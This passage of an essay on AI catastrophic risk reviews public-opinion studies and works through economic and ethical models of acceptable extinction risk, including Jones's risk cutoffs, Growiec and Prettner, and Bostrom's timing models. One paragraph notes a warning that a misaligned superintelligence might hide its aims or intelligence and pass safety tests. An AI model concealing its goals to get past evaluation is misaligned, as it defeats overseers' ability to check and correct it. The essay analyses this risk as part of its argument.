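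People may also accept that a danger exists and do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages might move 1,063 people to act. Extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the strongest. The researchers want the public to demand regulation, so they had a practical interest in getting this right. They argue that people push away reminders of death and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have lived through. At Harvard, by contrast, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But agreeing with a statement doesn't require acting on it, and that audience had already been willing to spend an evening at the event.

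Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) used a better method for finding out what people would give up, called a *conjoint experiment*. People choose between packages that differ in several ways at once, and researchers work out from many choices how much each feature matters. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. The preference was clear in every country except China, where the difference could have been due to chance, and it was stronger among people who thought AI was risky.

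Lundgren and Tallberg's study doesn't show whether learning about catastrophe makes people care less about innovation, because it varied the proposals but not what people believed about AI. People who think AI is risky also differ from others in many other ways. And "innovation" is a broad term that could mean a cure for cancer or a slightly better phone.

### An experiment that would measure both

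A study that combined the good features of these studies would get much closer to an answer. Researchers would recruit a random sample of the public and a separate sample of AI experts, ask them how much they already know about the subject, and have everyone record the three estimates from the imaginary reader's table. They would then randomly assign each person to read a full catastrophic scenario, an equally long and vivid account of the benefits, both, or something unrelated.

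*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answer questions, read a randomly assigned briefing packet about AI and answer again. But all the packets concern risks, because the researchers wanted to compare ways of describing AI, so the experiment can't be used to compare people who read about the risks with people who didn't.

After reading, people would repeat their estimates and then make a series of choices like this one. Programme A is expected to produce cures for most cancers by 2040, with a 3% chance of catastrophe. Programme B would produce them by 2050, with a 1% chance. Someone who finds the two equally good would accept ten years' delay to reduce the risk by two percentage points, which is five years for each point. If people who had read the scenario would accept ten years for each point, and people who had read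 the unrelated text would accept only five, the scenario would have changed the weight they gave to the benefits. A higher estimate of the risk couldn't explain the difference, because the programmes state the risks. (Some people won't believe the stated figures, so the researchers should ask about that too.)

The results could distinguish reactions that existing studies do not. If people's estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe rose but their choices between programmes stayed the same, they would have learned something about the danger without changing their values. If they also began to think cures less likely, although nothing in the text justified it, that would look like the affect heuristic. An extra group could read the same scenario while following the precautions against distortion, to test whether those precautions work.

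The researchers should ask everyone again after three months. They need a comparison group that reads something unrelated, because the news might change everybody's views in the meantime, as it would have during an experiment that began in August 2026. By the rule of thumb, detecting a difference of a quarter of a point would take roughly 16 × 1.44 ÷ 0.0625 ≈ 370 people per group, if answers vary as much as in Field's survey. If half of the participants drop out before the last survey, four groups would need about 3,000 people at the start, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment. Finding enough experts would be much harder.

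To study how examining a catastrophic scenario affects optimism about AI, researchers have to compare everyone who read the scenario with everyone who read an unrelated text, or identify the optimists from answers they gave before reading anything. Comparing only the people in each group who view AI favourably after reading could mislead, because the scenario may have turned the more doubtful optimists into pessimists. The remaining optimists would have been more convinced to begin with, so they might seem wiser or firmer than those in the other group even if reading the scenario had done nothing for them.

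## How to put growth, longer lives and extinction risk in one calculation

Someone might have to choose between cures in 2040 with a 3% chance of catastrophe and the same cures in 2050 with a 1% chance. They would have to compare years of life with a risk of extinction, and also with money if the AI makes people richer. Stanford economist Charles Jones measured all three in the same unit in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which American Economic Review: Insights published in 2024.

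Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth from its usual 2% a year to 10%, but might kill everyone. In a talk, *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), he compared this to the Manhattan Project physicists' worry about igniting the atmosphere, and asked how small the chance would need to be for them to go ahead. He made up his figures for the danger of AI. He wanted to find out which assumptions affect the answer most, not to settle whether to shut AI down.

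### What extra wealth is worth

Economists use *utility* as a measure of how well off a person is. Extra money adds less utility as people get richer, and the curvature parameter gamma (γ) measures how quickly the gain shrinks. When a person's yearly consumption (what they spend on goods and services) doubles, the value to them of one more dollar falls to a half if gamma is 1, to a quarter if it is 2 and to an eighth if it is 3. A gamma of 1 gives *logarithmic utility*, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so utility can rise without limit. If gamma is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling.

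Jones gives death a utility of zero on this scale and works out the value of being alive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide how safe to make a bridge or a road, equivalent to paying $1,000 to spare someone a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so this is $250,000 a year, or about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. Jones calls this ratio the value of a year of life.

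If c is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average, their yearly utility is 6 + log c when gamma is 1 and 7 − 1/c when gamma is 2. One unit of utility is worth about as much as a year of average consumption.

| Consumption compared with today | Yearly utility, gamma 1 | Yearly utility, gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 |
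| 55 times | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.0 |

For someone with a gamma of 2, the first doubling of wealth provides half of all the utility they could ever gain from getting richer. Nearly all of their utility comes from being alive at a decent standard of living, which they already have.

### How long to keep the AI running

In Jones's simpler model, society can run the AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off for good. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Running it for another year therefore adds 10% of a year's consumption to every later year. It also adds a 1% chance of losing every later year, and since a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the expected loss for each later year is 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is larger than the loss, so society switches the AI on.

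The bargain gets worse as people get richer, because a year of life becomes worth more compared with a year's consumption. Society should stop when

value of a year of life = growth ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10.

With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, so it reaches 10 when log c is 4 and c is about 55. At 10% growth, this takes 40 years. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving 40 years is about 67%, so this society accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 55 times richer. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Jones said in his talk that there was no way he would take that gamble and concluded that his own preferences weren't logarithmic.

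If gamma is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The society stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. If gamma is 3, it stops after less than two and a half years and accepts a 2% chance.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from the first year is 12% and the gain is still 10%, so no society should switch the AI on, whatever its gamma. The break-even point is about 1.7%. A society with logarithmic utility would therefore run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk were 1% but not use it at all if the risk were above 1.7%, and experts could hardly tell those risks apart. The change is steep but not sudden, since at 1.5% this society would still run the AI for nearly seven years and accept a total risk of about 10%.

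Faster growth has little effect on how much risk a society with a gamma of 2 would accept. If the AI raised consumption by 30% a year instead of 10%, with the yearly risk still at 1%, this society would end up more than four times richer but would accept a total risk of only 4.8%, up from 4.4%.

### One gamble, with longer lives

Jones's fuller model adds medicine, which the simpler model leaves out, and treats the decision as a single gamble. Society either adopts the AI or does not, and if it does, it faces the whole risk of extinction immediately. If people survive, consumption grows by 10% a year from then on. The AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

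Welfare in this model is the sum of everyone's utility over all future years, with later years counting for less. Their weight falls by 2% a year. Half of this fall comes from deaths, and the other half is a discount on the future after allowing for births. If gamma is 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c. The constant 7, added up for ever with a weight that falls by 2% a year, comes to 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. The 1/c that has to come off shrinks by a further 2% a year as consumption grows. Without AI, welfare per person alive today is therefore

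7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.

With the AI, consumption grows by 10% a year:

7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.

Extinction counts as zero, and at the risk cutoff the two options are worth the same:

(1 − risk cutoff) × 341.7 = 325, so the risk cutoff is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9%.

Extinction costs 325 and success gains 16.7, so the loss is almost twenty times as large as the gain.

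If the AI also halves the death rate, the weight of later years falls by only 1.5% a year, and welfare becomes

7 ÷ 0.015 − 1 ÷ (0.015 + 0.10) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.

The cutoff rises to 1 − 325 ÷ 458 = 29%. Growth contributes little to this, since the cutoff would still be about 26% if AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%.

Jones repeats the calculation for other values of gamma, and for a *singularity*, which in his model means that consumption becomes infinite straight away:

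| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

(In his talk he gave lower cutoffs for 10% growth, 2% and half a percent, for gammas of 2 and 3.)

With a gamma of 2, unlimited wealth raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Yearly utility cannot exceed 7, and ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people most of the way there. Longer life has no such ceiling, because each extra year adds another six or seven units. Halving the death rate raises the total weight of all future years by a third, from 50 to about 67. As Jones puts it, gains in life expectancy are "in the same units" as existential risk. People choose lives over goods such as televisions, but if an AI could cure heart disease, they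 would have to weigh the lives it could save against the lives it puts at risk.

### Where a catastrophic scenario enters

When studying a catastrophic scenario makes someone more worried, it changes only the risk in this calculation. Whether that changes the decision depends on the benefit. The imaginary reader of *AI 2027* put the risk at 10% just after reading and at 4% after checking the reasons. A society with a gamma of 2 that expected only faster growth would have had reason to refuse the AI at 10% but not at 4%. If it also expected people to live twice as long, it would not have had reason to refuse at either figure.

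Two people can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one expects the AI to bring wealth and the other expects it to bring medical advances. The imaginary reader also became slightly more hopeful about medical AI after thinking the story through. That change could matter more than the rise in the reader's overall risk estimate from 2% to 4%, provided the hope was for something as large as halving the death rate. Curing most cancers would be a much smaller benefit.

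The risk in the calculation has to be the chance of extinction given an AI powerful enough to bring the benefits, because, as Jones also notes, great benefits and great dangers tend to occur in the same futures. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers every future to 2100, including those in which AI never becomes that powerful. Comparing it directly with a cutoff of 4.9% would therefore make such an AI look safer than the superforecasters think it is.

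Many catastrophic scenarios don't end in extinction, and Jones's calculation doesn't treat them separately. One could add them by assigning each its own level of welfare. For example, a disaster that permanently halved welfare would have a cutoff of about 9%, compared with 4.9% for extinction. A permanent tyranny in which most people would rather be dead would have a lower cutoff than extinction, because its welfare would be below zero.

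### How much of the gain from longer life belongs to AI

The 29% cutoff seems suspiciously high, and one weak point is the baseline. Jones assumes that the death rate would stay at 1% without the AI, but ordinary medical research would presumably continue. If that research lowered the rate to 0.75%, welfare without AI would be 373 instead of 325, and the cutoff would fall to about 18%. The calculation should credit the AI only with the years of life that people wouldn't otherwise have had.

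Population size also matters. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate also means faster population growth, and he adds up the welfare of everybody who will ever live. If gamma is 2 and the discount rate is 1.45 percentage points lower, so that future generations count for more, the cutoff for a singularity without medical progress falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, as one might expect when there is more future to lose. With the halved death rate, the cutoff instead rises from 30% to 91%, because the weight of later years then falls by only 0.05% a year and a very long future with a growing population dominates the sum.

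Jones replies that permanent population growth isn't essential to the argument. Suppose the same number of people are born every year and each lives for 200 years instead of 100. Someone who adds up all their years, without discounting, would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to bring this about. That is a fair answer to the worry about endless growth, but the 50% still depends on the view that having twice as many people alive at once is twice as good.

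*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a blog post, lets AI raise population growth directly, from 1% to 2% a year, because the blogger found it odd that an AI able to double lifespans would leave the birth rate alone. If everyone's welfare is added up, as in Jones's model, society would accept a 52% risk of extinction. If extra people add less and less to the total, the figure falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how fast their value diminishes. In the 8% version, population growth hardly affects the result, so the figure is close to what a singularity alone would justify. These calculations are rough, but they show that a question in population ethics can affect the acceptable risk as much as any fact about AI.

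harsimony also asks what happens to a society that uses such cutoffs more than once. A society that took a 4.9% risk on ten separate occasions would have about a 40% chance of not surviving them all. At 29%, five occasions would leave it with a chance of survival of 18%. Each gamble might pass the test when society considered it alone, but the benefits run out faster than the dangers do, since nobody can halve the same deaths twice. The calculation should therefore cover the whole series of systems that a decision is likely to lead to.

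### Why poorer people would accept more risk

All these cutoffs are for someone with average American consumption. An extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so poorer people should be willing to take a greater risk for growth. Jones makes this point about low-income Americans and about the poorest countries. With a gamma of 2, his formulas give these results for people with half and twice the American average, if growth and death rates are the same for everyone:

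| Consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of own consumption | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 2.5 | 10% | 33% |
| The average | 6 | 4.9% | 29% |
| Twice the average | 13 | 2.4% | 27% |

When AI brings only growth, the poorer group accepts about four times as much risk as the richer one. When it also brings longer life, the two groups accept almost the same risk, because an extra year of life is worth having at any income. Governments seeking an international agreement on AI might therefore find it easier to agree about medical uses than about growth.

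The table's cutoffs for poorer people apply only if they share in the growth. If the owners of AI companies kept most of it, poorer people would bear the same risk of extinction for little in return, and their cutoff would be lower than the table shows. People differ in gamma as well as income. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones said that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. They may therefore be less cautious than the public, even though their wealth should make them more so.

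### Safety work and delay

Jones ends his paper by naming things he left out. Society could invest in safety to lower the risk before taking it, which he later studied in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). Society could also wait, and he suggests that this may be best while the risk is still falling, with his cutoffs applying once it stops.

His fuller model is easy to extend to a choice between going ahead now at a 3% risk and waiting ten years for a 1% risk. During the wait, growth stays at 2% and the death rate at 1%. If the AI brings only 10% growth and gamma is 2, going ahead now is worth 0.97 × 341.7 = 331.4 and waiting is worth 333.4, so waiting is slightly better. If the AI also halves the death rate, going ahead now is worth 444 and waiting is worth 428. In this second case, a ten-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the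 3% risk.

A society therefore can't decide what to do from a cutoff alone. A risk of 3% is below the cutoff in both cases, yet in one of them society does better to wait. Delay does little harm when people are waiting to become richer, because most of them will become richer anyway, but it does great harm when they are dying in the meantime, which is the point of Amodei's story about his father.

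### When everyone dies at once

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a reason to agree with them. A selfish person has no reason to care whether they die alone or with everyone else. A person who cares about their descendants does, because children can replace people who die separately, but extinction leaves no one to replace them. Suppose that each year 1% of people die and humanity also has a 1% chance of going extinct. A selfish person discounts the future by about 2% a year. A family whose births make up for its ordinary deaths discounts it only by the 1% chance of extinction.

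Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that people who recognise a risk of extinction have a reason to be less patient, since the future may never arrive, and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. If the yearly risk is 1%, humanity can expect to last another 100 years, and cutting the risk to 0.9% would add 11 years. If the yearly risk is 5%, it can expect 20 years, and cutting the risk to 4.9% would add less than half a year. On this view, a society that examined catastrophic scenarios and took them seriously might sensibly care more about getting the benefits of AI soon.

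But that depends on the danger continuing forever at the same rate. If AI poses a single large risk, as in Jones's fuller model, then cutting it from 10% to 9% saves as much of the future as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Most of the scenarios that frighten people, including *AI 2027*, describe one dangerous period rather than a risk that recurs every year. Readers who think humanity would be fairly safe after that period have no reason to become less patient about preventing disaster.

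### A much lower cutoff, and where it comes from

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), the most thorough extension of Jones's work, gives a far more cautious answer. It assumes a gamma of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, an AI that raises growth to 30% a year, and a discount rate of 3% a year. Under these assumptions, society should accept no more than a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. With logarithmic utility and everything else unchanged, the limit is 45%.

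A gamma of 1.5 would give a cutoff of about 10% in Jones's fuller model, so gamma can't explain why Growiec and Prettner's cutoff is so low. Theirs is low because of how they set the value of being alive. Jones bases this value on what people pay to avoid small risks. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the lowest consumption needed to survive, and the results in their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With a gamma of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. Using Jones's six in their example and changing nothing else raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%.

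Few people behave as though a year of their life were worth 400 years of spending, so the 0.28% is a poor guide to what society should accept. Jones's figure of six comes from how people deal with tiny risks on roads and at work, and nobody knows whether it applies when the risk is large and everyone shares it. Growiec and Prettner give a similar warning about gamma, which economists estimate from how people spread their spending over time and handle ordinary financial risks. Economists may be wrong to assume that it also determines how much extinction risk humanity should take.

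The paper is more useful on the timing of the catastrophe, which Jones doesn't examine. With the same assumptions as before, society should adopt an AI that is *certain* to cause extinction if the extinction comes at least 196 years later. With a discount of 3% a year, everything after that date makes up about 0.28% of the future's total value, which is why the same number appears twice. Some readers will take this result as a reason to distrust the discount rate. The economists also consider a danger that keeps rising as people get richer, and find that society should never accept it if gamma is 1.5. Scenarios with the same overall chance of extinction can therefore call for different decisions, depending on when the danger comes and whether it stops growing.

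### If the benefits come late

Growth of 10% a year would be extraordinary, and Jones chose the figure as a generous assumption about AI. His more recent work suggests that such growth may be a long way off. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his argument about *weak links*, the parts of a process that slow down all the others. Spending on software is about 2% of the American economy, so even free and unlimited software would make the country only modestly richer. In one of Jones's illustrations, an AI that replaced all cognitive labour would raise total output by 19%.

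*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides for a talk, reports simulations with growth of 2.3% to 3.0% a year if AI continues the automation of the past, and 4.7% to 13% if the whole economy improves as fast as computer chips have. At 3% growth, with a gamma of 2 and no change in the death rate, the cutoff in Jones's earlier model would be 1.5% instead of 4.9%. If growth reaches 10% but only after 20 years, the cutoff would be about 2.3%.

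AI's harms may arrive before most of its benefits. Jones points out that weak links slow down the benefits, because nearly all of them have to improve before the economy speeds up, while someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one. His 2023 model has the danger and the faster growth arrive at the same time. If the danger comes decades before most of the growth, society should accept less risk than that model suggests.

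The same objection applies less to medicine, which could advance before the rest of the economy. Conversable Economist suggests that better health may matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on total growth. Jones's cutoffs support that, though drug development also has weak links, such as clinical trials.

### Developers in a race

All of these calculations assume a single decision-maker who cares about everybody. Real developers compete, and each compares its own gains with its own losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-take-all race. In it, a developer deploys its AI once the prize is larger than the cost of investment divided by the chance that deployment is safe. The best threshold for society is higher, because the expected cost of ruin is added to the cost of investment before dividing. If the investment costs 10 units, deployment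 is 90% likely to be safe and the expected cost of ruin is 20, the developer deploys for a prize of about 11, when it should wait for a prize of about 33. The gap widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

Investors can make a similar mistake when deciding how much AI to build. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors who each pay for their own AI capacity but ignore how it adds to a risk that everyone shares. Under the model's conditions, they build too much, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off.

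A developer might study the catastrophic scenarios carefully, estimate the risk correctly and still go ahead when society should not. In his 2025 talk, Jones suggested that the heads of the AI laboratories would all prefer to slow down together, but that they race because each expects the others to carry on and to be less careful.

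## Whether people alive today gain by accepting a high risk of catastrophe

Jones adds up the welfare of everybody who will ever live, giving less weight to later years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks only what people alive now should want for themselves. Philosophers call this a *person-affecting* standpoint because it counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an *impersonal* standpoint also counts everyone who might live later. Bostrom concludes that people alive now would often gain by accepting a high probability of catastrophe.

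### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will kill them without it, and success would bring many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because someone who refuses to play stays safe.

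The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

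(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40, so the risk must be below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60 ≈ 33%.

These figures show when life expectancy rises, but they don't establish what risk is acceptable. Bostrom also posted the paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, on the forum LessWrong, where he told a critic that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading because the simple model ignores many important factors. The critic's reading was somewhat understandable, since Bostrom had put the words "Acceptable AI-risk" at the top of the tables that contain these results.

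The simple model also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the risk is 90% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Launching now would give people 140 expected years, far more than 40. But after ten years the risk would be down to 31%, and a person who waited could expect about 750 years, allowing for the chance of dying first. As with Jones's cutoffs, a risk below the break-even point does not by itself justify launching now.

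### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model includes the deaths that occur during a delay. Each year before the launch, 2.5% of people die, while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, another year of research lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting is also 2 points. The gain is only slightly larger than the loss, so the best wait is eight months. If the risk is 50%, a year of research lowers it by 5 points and the loss is only 1.25 points, so the best wait is much longer.

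In general, people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the death rate after it, and k is the speed at which the risk falls. With Bostrom's death rates, this gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
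| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The longest wait is justified when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, people die during a delay that does little to reduce the risk, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished. Both cases favour an early launch, but it carries a 50% chance of disaster when progress is very slow and about 1% when it is very fast.

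The model makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year before the launch, which gives people an average of 40 more years. But only about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. A rate of 0.9% roughly allows for the ageing of people already alive. At that rate, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait until it is about 7%, which takes nine and a half years instead of eight months. Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on specific numbers, but this correction affects one of his main conclusions, that the best delays are usually short.

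### Later years, better years and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one at a time. He discounts future years by 3% a year, assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and lets each extra year add less value than the one before. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launching, for several starting risks. The risk falls by 10% a year in the first three columns and by 1% a year in the last.

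| Model | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 50% risk, slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| With discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| And life twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | None |
| And diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the extra life lies centuries away. It also weakens a common objection to the paper, that its result depends entirely on the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom admitted on the forum he had chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". The critics are right about the 97%, which was calculated without discounting. With a 3% discount, the break-even risk between launching now and never launching is 15% if success gives people 60 years, 36% if it gives them 200, and 44% if it gives them 1,400. A billion years would raise it only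 to 45%. In the discounted model, the choice of discount rate therefore matters more than whether people live for 1,400 years or much longer.

The last refinement accounts for caution about gambling with one's life. As Bostrom says, few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He bases his measure of this caution on health economics research, and it implies that a person would accept the toss only if winning multiplied their remaining life by a little over two and a half. Many people would probably still refuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström suspects that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but nobody has much experience of choosing between lifespans that differ by centuries, so estimates based on ordinary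 lifespans may not carry over.

Even in the cautious version, someone who starts from a 50% risk and waits the recommended 8.4 years launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with their work. In one version of his model, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70% a year for roughly the first four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and it lowers the risk to about 10% in the first case and 26% in the second.

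Bostrom sums up this reasoning in the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry to build the system and then pause before deploying it. Suppose the system is five years away and safety research would cut the risk by only 5% a year until then. If developers could skip those five years, under his model they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years, even at a starting risk of 50%.

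Hurrying is much easier than pausing. Bostrom himself says that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it might lose its lead long before a 1.3-year pause ended. A developer that hurried as advised and then found it couldn't pause without losing its lead would launch at a 50% risk instead of 26%. The advice also depends on the burst of safety progress, which is a plausible guess about research on a system that doesn't exist yet.

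In Bostrom's most elaborate model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is and test it repeatedly. They launch sooner if it passes and later if it fails, which is better than fixing a date in advance. In one version, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait by about two years. Bostrom assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often. Häggström, commenting on Amodei rather than on these tests, warns that a misaligned superintelligence may hide its aims or its intelligence, and he sees growing evidence in present systems of the awareness needed to do so. If it did, the most dangerous systems might pass the tests.

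Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could do harm. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, move research into secret military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. A commenter on the forum objected that most of the items on his list describe pauses that fail, so they don't count against a pause that works. That is true, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause can't be sure it will work.

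### Who gets the extra years

A launch would expose everyone to the same catastrophe, but the break-even risk varies widely between people, which an average doesn't show. In the modest version of the simple model, superintelligence adds 20 years of life. An 80-year-old with eight years left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 71%, since 1 − 8 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.71. For a child with 75 years left, the break-even risk is 21%. The child also has more time to wait while researchers make the system safer.

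Bostrom recognises this conflict. He argues that if society gives priority to the worst off, it should launch superintelligence earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. He rejects the objection that seventy years is a full life and the young therefore have the stronger claim. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superintelligence might remedy. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to risk a child's life to extend their own.

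The model also assumes that everyone would get the treatment. If only one person in twenty did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be

0.05 × 1,400 + 0.95 × 40 = 108 years,

and the break-even risk would still be 63%. But nineteen people in twenty would bear that risk without gaining a single year. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country, or people who take part in the launch, might benefit more than others, but he leaves such questions outside the paper.

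A launch could also go wrong without killing everyone immediately. One forum critic feared an AI that faithfully obeys a few powerful people, who then keep everyone else in servitude for ever. If that were worse than death, it would lower the break-even risk. Bostrom, by contrast, argues that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. Anyone who uses his figures needs to specify which of these outcomes their risk estimate covers.

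### Longer life by other means

Medical progress without AI lowers the break-even risk, as it lowered Jones's cutoffs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that medicine will give people alive now the same 1,400 years without superintelligence. The baseline is then 0.5 × 1,400 + 0.5 × 40 = 720 years, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 49%.

Katja Grace made a similar point in 2015 in *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book. She argued that people who take the person-affecting view should fear existential risk again as soon as society has "some modest chance" of greatly extending life with specific technologies. Such a chance does lower the break-even risk, but in the simple model a modest chance isn't enough to support her conclusion, because with a 10% chance the break-even risk is still 87%.

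Better medicine has more effect on when to launch. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying in the meantime than they now face in ten years. He also calculates that if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as developers had the system, the best pause with a 50% starting risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. It would grow to 14.9 years if people discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

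A critic commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper gives no estimate of how likely a medical breakthrough is, although Bostrom concedes that one could change the timing considerably. Replying to another reader, Bostrom said that longevity medicine had progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counted this as a further reason to pause late rather than early. He also thought there was some chance that bodies could already be preserved well enough for later revival, but hardly anyone signs up for this. Because he gave no probability for a breakthrough, a reader who expects one within twenty years has good reason to disregard the short waits in his paper.

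### An operation on everyone

A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but a single launch of superintelligence would put everybody at risk, including people who are young and healthy or who don't want to live for centuries. Häggström calls the paper's failure to discuss consent shockingly elitist. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The American polls of 2026 suggest that this would be hard to get, since most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast.

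In a related complaint on the forum, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, said that the analysis puts a social planner in the patient's place. Bostrom answered that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that the decision will probably come from far from ideal processes anyway. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle a developer who finds the result convincing to act on it for everyone else.

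Delay also raises a problem of consent, because a dying person who would gladly take the risk has not agreed to wait. Another commenter argued that a government that blocks AI-driven cures harms such patients, much as a gunman who stopped a surgeon would. His opponent thought that people have no right to discoveries nobody has made yet, so slowing research merely withholds a benefit. Even if patients have no such right, they still die, and a majority that votes for delay should take their deaths into account.

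### People who don't exist yet

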